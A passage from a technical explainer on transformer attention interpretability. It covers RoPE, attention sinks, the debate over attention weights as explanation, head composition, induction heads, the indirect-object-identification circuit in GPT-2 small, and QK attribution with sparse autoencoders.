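      = x_dest^T W_Q^T R(t_source − t_dest) W_K x_source

With RoPE, the head has one QK matrix, W_Q^T R W_K, for each distance between source and destination. For example, if RoPE turns a plane by 60 degrees per position, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before the rotation, their score is 1 at distance zero, 0.5 at distance one and −1 at distance three. The OV matrix doesn't change, because RoPE doesn't rotate the values.

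RoPE also removes most of the freedom in M. The rotation stands between W_Q^T and W_K, so M cancels only if it commutes with the rotations at every distance. Yao and colleagues show that if all the planes turn at different speeds, M can only rotate and rescale each plane separately. For d_head = 64, this leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other freedom remains on the query-key side, while N can still be any invertible matrix.

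To store weights with fewer bits, *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for an equivalent set with fewer extreme values. It rotates the value and output weights but not the query and key weights, because RoPE permits too few rotations of queries and keys to help.

Since M can no longer mix planes, the model's behaviour fixes how much each plane contributes to a score. We can therefore ask whether a head relies on fast planes, which distinguish nearby positions, or on slow ones, which hardly respond to small changes in distance. Angles between whole keys are still arbitrary, because M can stretch one plane and not another. The keys in the table above would be an example if their two coordinates belonged to different planes. The model's behaviour also still fixes the QK vocabulary table, but we need a separate table for each distance.

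RoPE gives the key bias an effect, because the rotation makes its terms depend on where the source is:

| Term in the score | Without RoPE | With RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Destination and source | Favors certain pairs of tokens | Favors certain pairs at certain distances |
| Query bias and source | Favors certain sources | Favors certain sources at certain distances |
| Destination and key bias | No effect | Lets a destination favor certain distances |
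| Query bias and key bias | No effect | Favors certain distances for all tokens |

Pythia and Qwen 2.5 are examples of models that combine RoPE with key biases.

A separate QK matrix for every distance is awkward to analyze. Franco and colleagues avoid this in their circuit-tracing method, ACC++, by moving the biases and rotations into the token vectors. For the query bias, they find a vector c with W_Q c = b_Q and add it to x_dest. For the rotation, they find a matrix T with W_Q T = R(t_dest) W_Q and multiply the result by T. They treat the source in the same way. The score is then exactly

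    (T_dest (x_dest + c_dest))^T W_QK (T_source (x_source + c_source))

with a single W_QK for the head. This requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank and to be far enough from losing it that rounding errors stay small. Franco and colleagues checked both conditions in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

The dependence on distance remains, but it is now in the token vectors, so the same residual vector becomes a different input to W_QK at each position. Using W_QK, the matrix for distance zero, is also a convention. One could use the matrix for another distance and adjust the source vectors to match, but that matrix's most important directions would generally be different.

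### Normalized queries and keys

Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 also normalize each query and key before rotating it. Apart from learned gains, the score is then proportional to

    x_dest^T W_Q^T R W_K x_source / (|W_Q x_dest| × |W_K x_source|)

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. Doubling W_Q alone now has no effect. But the changed weights in the table above would no longer be equivalent to the original ones, because stretching one coordinate changes the lengths by different amounts for different tokens.

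Yao and colleagues point out that angles between keys would be meaningful if the architecture allowed only uniform rescaling. This normalization imposes that restriction, so the model's behavior fixes the pre-gain angles between keys. The gains bring back some freedom, since tripling the query gains in one plane and dividing the key gains there by three leaves the behavior unchanged.

The score is no longer bilinear, because the lengths in the denominator depend on the tokens. Researchers can still compute a vocabulary table by dividing each entry by the two lengths. To split a score exactly into pairs of features, they have to hold both lengths at the values recorded for that text, as they already do with layer normalization.

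### Shared and compressed keys and values

Keys and values take up a lot of memory during text generation, because the model stores them for every earlier token. Grouped-query attention reduces this by having several heads share one W_K and one W_V, while each head keeps its own W_Q and W_O. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads in each layer but eight sets of keys and values. Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 also use grouped-query attention.

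Each head still has its own two matrices:

    W_QK,i = W_Q,i^T W_K        W_OV,i = W_O,i W_V

All the methods for reading W_QK and W_OV therefore still apply, with the rotation inserted where the model uses RoPE. But the heads in a group are no longer independent on the source side, because they compute keys from the same d_head directions and take their payload from another shared set of d_head directions. They can differ only in how each destination's query weights the shared key directions and in where they write the result. An edit to W_K therefore changes the routing of the whole group.

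Nguyen and Montúfar prove that each group has a single M and a single N when attention has no RoPE or biases and conditions like those of the theorem above hold. Value vectors can therefore be compared between heads in the same group, though not between heads in general.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model and kept in V3, compresses each source into one short vector for all the heads in a layer. Each head then computes its own keys and values from that vector. If W_C is the compressing matrix, and W_K,i and W_V,i now act on the compressed vector, the products are

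    W_QK,i = W_Q,i^T W_K,i W_C        W_OV,i = W_O,i W_V,i W_C

apart from a normalization of the compressed vector. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 heads of a layer take their payload from the same 512 numbers per source. The coordinates of the compressed vector are as arbitrary as those of keys and values, because later matrices can undo a rotation of them.

RoPE would put a rotation between W_Q,i^T and W_K,i, so DeepSeek's design keeps position separate. Each head has a few extra query coordinates that the model rotates and compares with a small rotated key shared by all heads. The result depends on distance and is added to the unrotated part of the score. The unrotated part has a single QK matrix per head, so its vocabulary table is the same at every distance.

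## Does attending to a token mean using it?

Payloads differ in size, so a token with a small attention weight can contribute more to a head's output than one with a large weight. The largest weights in an attention pattern therefore don't necessarily identify the tokens the head uses most.

Suppose a head gives source A a weight of 0.9 and source B a weight of 0.1, and the payload W_OV x_source has length 0.1 for A and 5 for B. A then contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and B contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. B's contribution is more than five times as large, even though a plot of the attention pattern would show mostly A.

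### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about reading attention weights began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which mainly studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a classifier turned the average into a prediction.

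Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. For a BiLSTM on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suspect that the BiLSTM causes the mismatch, because its vector for one word also carries information about the surrounding words.

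Jain and Wallace also kept a trained network's vectors and replaced its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for very different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste", but weights that favored "was" gave the same prediction. Such replacements existed for many texts, so they concluded that a map of attention weights can't establish which words were responsible for the prediction.

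In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the replacement test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. On two news datasets, a network with uniform attention did about as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

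Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. They succeeded, though the patterns differed less than those in the replacement test. To see whether the patterns were equally good, they imposed them on a simple network that sees each word without its context. These are its F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on film reviews:

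| Attention weights imposed on the simple network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 |

The replacement test could show that more than one attention pattern can produce the same prediction, but not that the actual pattern played no part in producing it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment shows that learned attention weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. It doesn't show that a model relies on each word in proportion to its weight.

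Jain and Wallace could change attention weights with little effect on the prediction partly because different weights can give the same weighted sum of payloads. In the three-token toy head, the second and third sources have the same payload, so the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.8, 0.2 and 0. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, so two patterns that produce the same output become identical.

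### Weighing the payload

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each attention weight by the length of the payload, as in the example of A and B. They measured that length after applying W_O, so it doesn't depend on how W_OV is split into W_V and W_O.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words. BERT's heads give large weights to punctuation and to the markers that open a text and separate its passages, but the researchers found that these tokens contribute little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and payload length was −0.69, so the two largely cancel. For ordinary tokens, it was −0.06. BERT also gives common words shorter payloads but not consistently smaller weights, so studying routing alone would not reveal this difference.

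Length still ignores direction, and payloads that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each weighted payload extends along the head's output:

    contribution = weight × (|payload| / |output|) × cos(payload, output)

The contributions of all sources add up to 100 percent. If the payloads of A and B are perpendicular, A contributes 3 percent and B 97 percent. If A's payload points in the opposite direction from B's, A contributes −22 percent and B 122 percent.

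To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by several methods in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set the payloads of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights gave the least reliable ranking. Including payload length improved the ranking, and including direction improved it most. The version with direction compared each payload with the whole layer's output, so it also accounted for differences between heads.

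In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5 percent of the variance in contributions, or 45 percent excluding the first token. These figures depend on accepting the new measure, so the removal test is the stronger evidence. It supports the narrow conclusion that a large weight doesn't imply a large contribution.

### Attention sinks

The first token makes such a difference because it is usually an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from many destinations almost regardless of its content. Often it just marks the beginning of the text.

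In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B give this marker at least 80 percent of their attention on average. The share was 73 percent in the 70B model and 78 percent in the 405B model. In the baseline language model trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first token received 46.7 percent of all attention, and 83 percent in one layer.

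The sink's payloads are small. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that the median length of the sink's value vector was between 5 and 30 percent of the typical length in the same head, across five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. They measured values before W_O, so the exact ratios depend partly on how each model divides W_OV between W_V and W_O. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured payloads after W_O, and both groups found that the sink's vector points slightly against those of the other tokens.

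Several steps seem to turn the first token into a sink. It can attend only to itself, so its attention output doesn't mix in other tokens. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) cites an experiment in which blocking a later token from attending to earlier positions made that token a sink too. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that an early MLP layer often then writes enormous values into a few coordinates of the first token, and normalization turns its vector into nearly the same vector for every text. Later heads can learn to give that vector a high score. Sinks still formed when Sun and colleagues changed the normalization to suppress the enormous values, so those values aren't essential.

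Sinks can also form at tokens other than the first. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker ones that last 2 to 22 layers and appear where the first token receives the least attention.

### Why heads use sinks

The most common explanation is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so attending to the marker leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

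A softmax head needs a sink to do nothing, because its attention weights must sum to one and so it can't ignore every source. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves this for a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Away from the trigger, attention to ordinary tokens adds their payloads to the output, so these would have to be almost zero. But the same payloads have to supply the average at the trigger. A one-layer model can therefore solve the task only by putting nearly all its attention on the beginning marker whenever there is no trigger. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that some layer has a sink at some position. If the attention weights don't have to sum to one, a model can solve the task without a sink.

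Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between zero and one computed from the destination's vector. The gate gives a head another way to add little or nothing. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the gated models predicted text better. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every good language model needs sinks.

Barbero and colleagues argue that it is useful for a head to do nothing, because repeated averaging would otherwise make the vectors at different positions too similar. In small models that they trained on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became common at longer lengths. They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread further through the model when they removed the beginning marker. The second result is harder to interpret, because removing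 the marker can damage a model that was always trained with it. In one of their small models, removing the marker raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Other evidence suggests that a sink's small payload has a use of its own. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it toward zero in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They propose that the sink cancels the combined effect of many small weights on other tokens. Suppose the other tokens have an average payload of (1, 0) and the sink has (−0.2, 0). If the sink's weight is a, the output is

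    (1 − a) × (1, 0) + a × (−0.2, 0) = (1 − 1.2a, 0)

The output is zero when a is about 0.83, but has length 0.2 when the sink receives all the attention. Real payloads point in less directly opposite directions, so they only partly cancel.

A few sinks carry a substantial payload. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two groups of sinks in transformers that process images. One group had very short value vectors, and setting these to zero made little difference. The other had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position, so removing their contribution changed the model's representations. Adding gates eliminated the first group but increased the second.

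*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models that process both images and text. In most of these models, sinks in the image received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the output vector. In Gemma 4, sinks with the same attention pattern had value vectors of ordinary size, and the model depended on them.

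A bright column over the first token therefore usually means that a head is contributing little at those destinations, but confirming this requires checking the payload. Deleting the column and rescaling the remaining weights can make a nearly inactive head look busy. If a head puts 0.97 on the first token, 0.02 on one word and 0.01 on another, rescaling turns the last two into 0.67 and 0.33. The weight on the first token also determines how much weight is left for the other payloads, so the weights can themselves carry information.

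### From a head's output to the logits

To see what a weighted payload does to the prediction, we can apply the unembedding to it. If u_t is the row of W_U for output token t, then

    direct contribution to logit t = weight × (u_t · W_OV x_source) / s

Here x_source is the normalized source vector, and s is the size of the final residual vector, held at its recorded value. Adding these numbers over all sources gives the head's direct contribution to the logit. The formula extends the OV vocabulary table from raw embeddings to the vectors a head receives.

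Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so it is clearer to compare two candidate words. Let A's payload be (0.1, 0) and B's be (0, 5), and suppose that subtracting the row for "is" from the row for "are" gives (1, 0). With s = 1, the different measures give these results:

| Measure | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length of weighted payload | 0.09 | 0.5 |
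| Share of the head's output | 3% | 97% |
| Direct effect on "are" minus "is" | +0.09 | 0 |

B supplies almost all of the output but has no direct effect on the choice between "are" and "is". It could still raise the logits of other words, or later layers could use it.

Those later layers can cancel what a head writes, so the projection may not match the effect of removing the head. Elhage and colleagues found signs that some heads and MLP neurons delete information by reading it and writing its negative. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "are", and a later layer responds by subtracting 2. The projection correctly assigns +2 to the head and −2 to the later layer, but removing the head would remove both effects and leave the logit unchanged.

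The projection can also miss a head that the prediction depends on. The unembedding reads only the final vector at the position where the model is predicting, so a head that writes at an earlier position contributes nothing directly. Its payload can still reach the prediction if a later head carries it to that position. Elhage and colleagues call this combination of heads a virtual attention head. The payload can also alter the prediction by passing through an MLP layer or by changing where a later head attends.

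## How does what one head moves change where another attends?

From the second layer on, a head computes its attention scores from vectors that already contain the outputs of earlier heads. Researchers call it composition when a later head uses an earlier head's output. The later head can use that output in its query, key or value, so there are three kinds of composition. Query- and key-composition change where the later head attends, while value-composition changes what information it moves.

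### Three ways into a later head

Take one head in the first layer and one in the second. Let W_OV,1 be the first head's OV matrix, and let m be the weighted average of the vectors that the first head attends to from a given position. If we leave out other heads, MLP layers and normalization, the vector at that position after the first layer is x + W_OV,1 m. The second head's score is then

    (x_dest + W_OV,1 m_dest)^T W_QK,2 (x_source + W_OV,1 m_source)

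      = x_dest^T W_QK,2 x_source                    (no composition)
      + m_dest^T W_OV,1^T W_QK,2 x_source           (query-composition)
      + x_dest^T W_QK,2 W_OV,1 m_source             (key-composition)
      + m_dest^T W_OV,1^T W_QK,2 W_OV,1 m_source    (both)

The first term depends only on the destination and source tokens. The others also depend on the tokens the first head attended to, so a table over pairs of tokens can't contain them.

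Value-composition appears in the second head's output. Let a(i, j) be the first head's attention weight from position i to position j, and b(i, j) the second head's. The part of the output that passes through both heads is

    sum over j of [ sum over i of b(dest, i) × a(i, j) ] × W_OV,2 W_OV,1 x_j

This has the same form as the output of a single head. The bracket acts as the attention weight on token j, and these weights sum to one. The product W_OV,2 W_OV,1 acts as the OV matrix, and its rank is no higher than either factor's. This is the virtual attention head of the previous section. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into one that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suspect that virtual heads attend two back instead. Many virtual heads are possible,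 since GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

The other two kinds of composition don't reduce to a combined head. Their terms enter the second head's attention scores before the softmax, so they change how that head divides its attention without adding a separate piece to the output. Even a virtual head is a head only if we hold the attention patterns fixed. Its attention weights are the product of two softmax patterns, and generally no single QK matrix would produce them.

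### Induction, token by token

The best-understood use of key-composition is the induction head. In text of the form "A B ... A", an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. B's embedding contains no information about the token before it, so an earlier head has to add that information at B's position.

If the residual stream at each position has one block of coordinates for the current token and a second, initially empty block for the previous token, a previous-token head in the first layer can fill the second block. The head attends one position back, and its OV matrix copies the token from the first block at that position into the second block at the current position. In the text "A B C A", preceded by a start marker, the head writes A into the second block at B.

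The induction head is in the second layer. Its query reads the destination's first block, and its key reads each source's second block. Let W_QK give a score of ln 16 when the two match and 0 otherwise. From the last A, the scores and weights are:

| Source | First block | Second block | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Start | Start | 0 | 0.05 |
| A | A | Start | 0 | 0.05 |
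| B | B | A | ln 16 | 0.8 |
| C | C | B | 0 | 0.05 |
| A (destination) | A | C | 0 | 0.05 |

The induction head's OV matrix copies the first block to the output, so the logits rise by 0.8 for B, 0.1 for A and 0.05 for C. Replacing the first A with C puts C in the second block at B, so the score falls from ln 16 to 0, even though the destination is still A and the source is still B.

Induction heads can also use query-composition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a version in which an earlier head finds the first A and copies its position embedding to the second A. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to B. This requires position information in the residual stream, and rotary embeddings don't add any there.

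Models that fill in masked tokens need both query and key composition at once. A mask hides the token at the destination, so that token's embedding can't supply a query. *Induction in Both Directions* reports that a first-layer head copies a neighbouring token to the mask, where the copy shapes the query, and to the source, where it shapes the key.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction mechanism in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. They scored the composition between every first-layer head and every second-layer head. Only key-composition stood out, and it linked several second-layer heads, the induction heads, to a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token.

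If this mechanism is right, the key-composition term should favor matching tokens. Written over the vocabulary, the term is the table W_E^T W_QK,2 W_OV,1 W_E, whose eigenvalues should be mostly positive, like those of a copying head's OV table. Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues in both the key-composition table and the OV table for all the induction heads. They had selected these heads for their large key-composition, but that didn't guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a large term can also have negative ones.

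Positive eigenvalues show matching and copying only on average, so the behavioral test is stronger evidence. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Statistics about which words usually follow which are useless here, but the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues later corrected their composition figure. Their software had reordered matrix products to save time, which leaves eigenvalues unchanged but can change the size of the product. For instance, if A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], AB is zero but BA is not. The faulty calculation happened to respond strongly to induction and filter out other composition. In the corrected figure, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that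 attends to the last several tokens. The claim that only one first-layer head took part was therefore wrong, but the basic mechanism still held.

They tested value-composition separately, in case many weak virtual heads mattered together. They froze all attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly. The first run left out all head outputs, and each later run used the outputs saved from the run before, which allowed paths through one more head. Paths through two heads improved the model's predictions only slightly. This isn't evidence against query- or key-composition, because the frozen patterns already include their effects.

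Removing heads gives some evidence from larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports what happened to accuracy on artificial induction sequences after the removal of eight or nine previous-token heads, or of a matched random set:

| Model | Before | Without previous-token heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0% | 2.20% |
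| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The first two rows fit the mechanism, but these models could hardly do the task to begin with. In OLMoE, removing random heads did most of the same damage.

The connections between heads need not be one-to-one, either. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model to label images from examples in its context. The model developed three previous-token heads, each of which could alone support at least one of the strongest induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percent because the others together compensated. A test that removes one head at a time can therefore miss a connection that the model uses. Induction heads in language models also match contexts that are similar but not identical.

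### Steering attention away from a name

The standard example of query-composition comes from GPT-2 small. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3 percent of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. They traced this to a circuit of 26 heads.

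The circuit ends in three "name mover" heads. At the last word, they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and their OV matrices copy whichever name they attend to. Copying doesn't explain why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", which is also a name and occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for earlier heads that affect the name movers' queries. They didn't look for effects on the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little information about the task.

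Their test, path patching, uses the original sentence and a second version with three unrelated names. For each earlier head, it has three steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record every head's output.
2. Run the original again with the earlier head's output taken from the second sentence and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record the query that the name mover would now compute.
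3. Run the original once more, replace only that query, let everything after it change, and measure the logit difference.

With the other heads held fixed, the change can reach the query directly or through MLP layers, but not through another head. Wang and colleagues averaged the effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. Patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" toward the first "John", so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads (S for subject).

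To find out what these heads write, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, swapped the positions, or both. The table gives the resulting logit difference, which is positive when the model prefers "Mary":

| Information about the repeated name | Correct position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
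| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results roughly follow 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the swapped one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The S-inhibition heads thus mainly transmit where the first "John" is and, to a lesser extent, which name is repeated. The position seems to be relative, because adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference.

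The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from heads that wrote it there. Tracing the circuit further back brings in the other two kinds of composition:

| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | What reads their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
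| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | Last word | "Mary" | The logits |

The induction heads matter here for the position their output conveys, not for the word "went" that they would normally copy. When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference fell at least 88 percent as much as it did when they altered the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

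With the remaining heads fixed at their average outputs, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, but it is still incomplete. A search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Later studies have traced the same task through single directions inside these heads.

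If detecting a repeated name steers the name movers away from it, repeating "Mary" as well should make them less reliable. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly preferred "John" in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 percent.

### The same task without composition

A model can solve a simplified version of the task without composition. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models on six-token sequences: a start marker, two names, one of those names again, a second marker and the answer. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about one half, while a one-layer model with two heads was always right.

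Heads in the same layer can't read each other's output, so neither could tell the other which name to avoid. Their outputs add up instead. The first head's output pointed mostly in the direction of the sum of the two names, and the second head's in the direction of the correct name minus the wrong one:

    (correct + wrong) + (correct − wrong) = 2 × correct

The match was only approximate, since the second head's output also had a component along the sum.

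Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's query input lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points. Subtracting it from the value input lowered accuracy by 93 points, and subtracting it from the key input lowered it by 27. This model used composition, even though the one-layer model can do the task without it.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because the models learn many tasks at once. The comparison supports this only weakly, because there were just 60 possible sequences, all in the training data, and the repeated name was always in the same place. A head could learn to subtract whatever name was there, whereas GPT-2 small has to find the repeated name in sentences of different lengths and wordings. Still, the result shows that solving the task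 doesn't prove that a model has a circuit like GPT-2's, so researchers have to test for the connections in each model.

### Scoring connections from the weights

Path patching requires a task and suitable prompts. Elhage and colleagues proposed composition scores, which need only the weights:

    query: |W_QK,2^T W_OV,1| / (|W_QK,2| × |W_OV,1|)
    key:   |W_QK,2 W_OV,1|   / (|W_QK,2| × |W_OV,1|)
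    value: |W_OV,2 W_OV,1|   / (|W_OV,2| × |W_OV,1|)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score is zero if the later head reads from none of the directions that the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues also subtracted the score expected from random matrices of the same shape.

The scores helped reveal the induction mechanism in a two-layer model, but they work less well in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small don't reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became clearer when they split each head's matrix into single directions and scored these separately. This revealed the query link from the S-inhibition heads to a name mover and the value link from a duplicate-token head to the S-inhibition heads, but not the key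 link from a previous-token head to an induction head.

One weakness is that the score mixes overlap with strength. For example, an earlier head might write to two perpendicular directions, with strength 10 in the first and 1 in the second. A later head reads two directions equally strongly, but the earlier head writes to only one of them. The score is 0.70 if they share the strong direction and 0.07 if they share the weak one.

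The score also depends on how many directions a head uses. Two heads that each use a single direction score 1 if the directions match. Two heads that use 64 directions equally strongly score only 0.125, even if all 64 match. The forum post *formalizing composition* describes a remedy by Nick Turner and Jack Strand. They pair the strengths of the two matrices from largest to smallest, which gives the largest norm the product could have, and divide by that norm instead. Two heads whose directions match in order of strength then score 1, however many directions they use.

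Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore strength altogether. They compare the set of directions that the earlier head's W_O can write to with the set that the later head's W_Q, W_K or W_V reads. The projection kernel measures their overlap:

    projection kernel = cos² θ_1 + cos² θ_2 + ... + cos² θ_m

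Here m is the head dimension. The first angle, θ_1, is the smallest between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. In the example above, the kernel is 1 in both cases because the heads share one direction. In GPT-2 small, its maximum is 64, and random sets average about 5.3.

To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small and checked how early the ranking brought up heads with known roles, mostly from the IOI circuit. The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, with a maximum of 1, averaged over the three kinds of composition:

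| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 |

In GPT-2 small, a quarter of the heads counted as known, so a random ranking would score about 0.25, and the composition score does barely better than that. The kernel does better, but three other similarity measures beat it on value-composition. The test also gives credit for known heads even when the pair containing them has no known connection. Some documented links in the IOI circuit had small kernel values and didn't appear among the top 30 pairs of their kind.

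Because the kernel ignores strength, it gives a direction that a head hardly uses the same weight as the head's main direction, although the main one usually influences the later head more. Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that composition scores change if we insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two heads. The kernel has the same problem, because the insertion can also change the angles between the sets of directions.

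Grouped-query attention makes the scores less specific to individual heads. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) maps possible connections among all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using the norms of the products without dividing by the norms of the separate matrices. Heads that share keys and values had almost identical patterns of incoming key- and value-composition, with average cosine similarities of 0.997 and 0.995. So the map can suggest which group reads an earlier head's output through its keys or values, but it hardly distinguishes the heads within that group.

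All these measures describe what a later head could read from an earlier one. They leave out the MLP layers between the two heads, and they don't show what the earlier head writes on a particular text. For instance, if the earlier head writes the same vector at every source position, key-composition adds the same amount to all of a destination's scores. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so the later head's attention stays the same however high the composition score is.

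## Can named features explain why a head attended to a token?

To find out what made a head attend to a token in a given text, Kamath and colleagues write the two residual vectors that determine an attention score as sums of labeled features and calculate how much each pair of features adds to the score. They call this QK attribution and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic.

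### Multiplying out a score

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the residual vectors at the two positions as

    x_dest   = sum over i of f_i d_i + b + e_dest
    x_source = sum over j of g_j d_j + b + e_source

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i and g_j are the features' activations at the destination and the source. The bias b is a constant vector that the SAE learns, and each error e is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Substituting both lines into the formula for the score gives

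    score = sum over i, j of f_i g_j × (d_i^T W_QK d_j)    (pairs of features)
          + terms that contain b but no error              (bias)
          + terms that contain e_dest or e_source          (error)

The bracket in the first line depends only on the weights and the dictionary. It is an entry in a table like the QK vocabulary table, but with features in place of tokens, so it can be used in any layer. In the July 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah writes that for an induction head, the table's large entries should pair a feature X at the destination with the feature "the previous token was X" at the source.

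Suppose features P and Q are active at the destination, at 2 and 1, and features R and S are active at the source, at 1 and 3. Let the table for the head be:

| | R (active at 1) | S (active at 3) |
|---|---|---|
| P (active at 2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q (active at 1) | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Multiplying each entry by both activations gives 1.0 for P with R, 0 for P with S, −0.2 for Q with R and 1.2 for Q with S. If the bias and error terms are zero, the score is 2.0. Q with S contributes the most because S is so active, even though P with R has the larger entry in the table.

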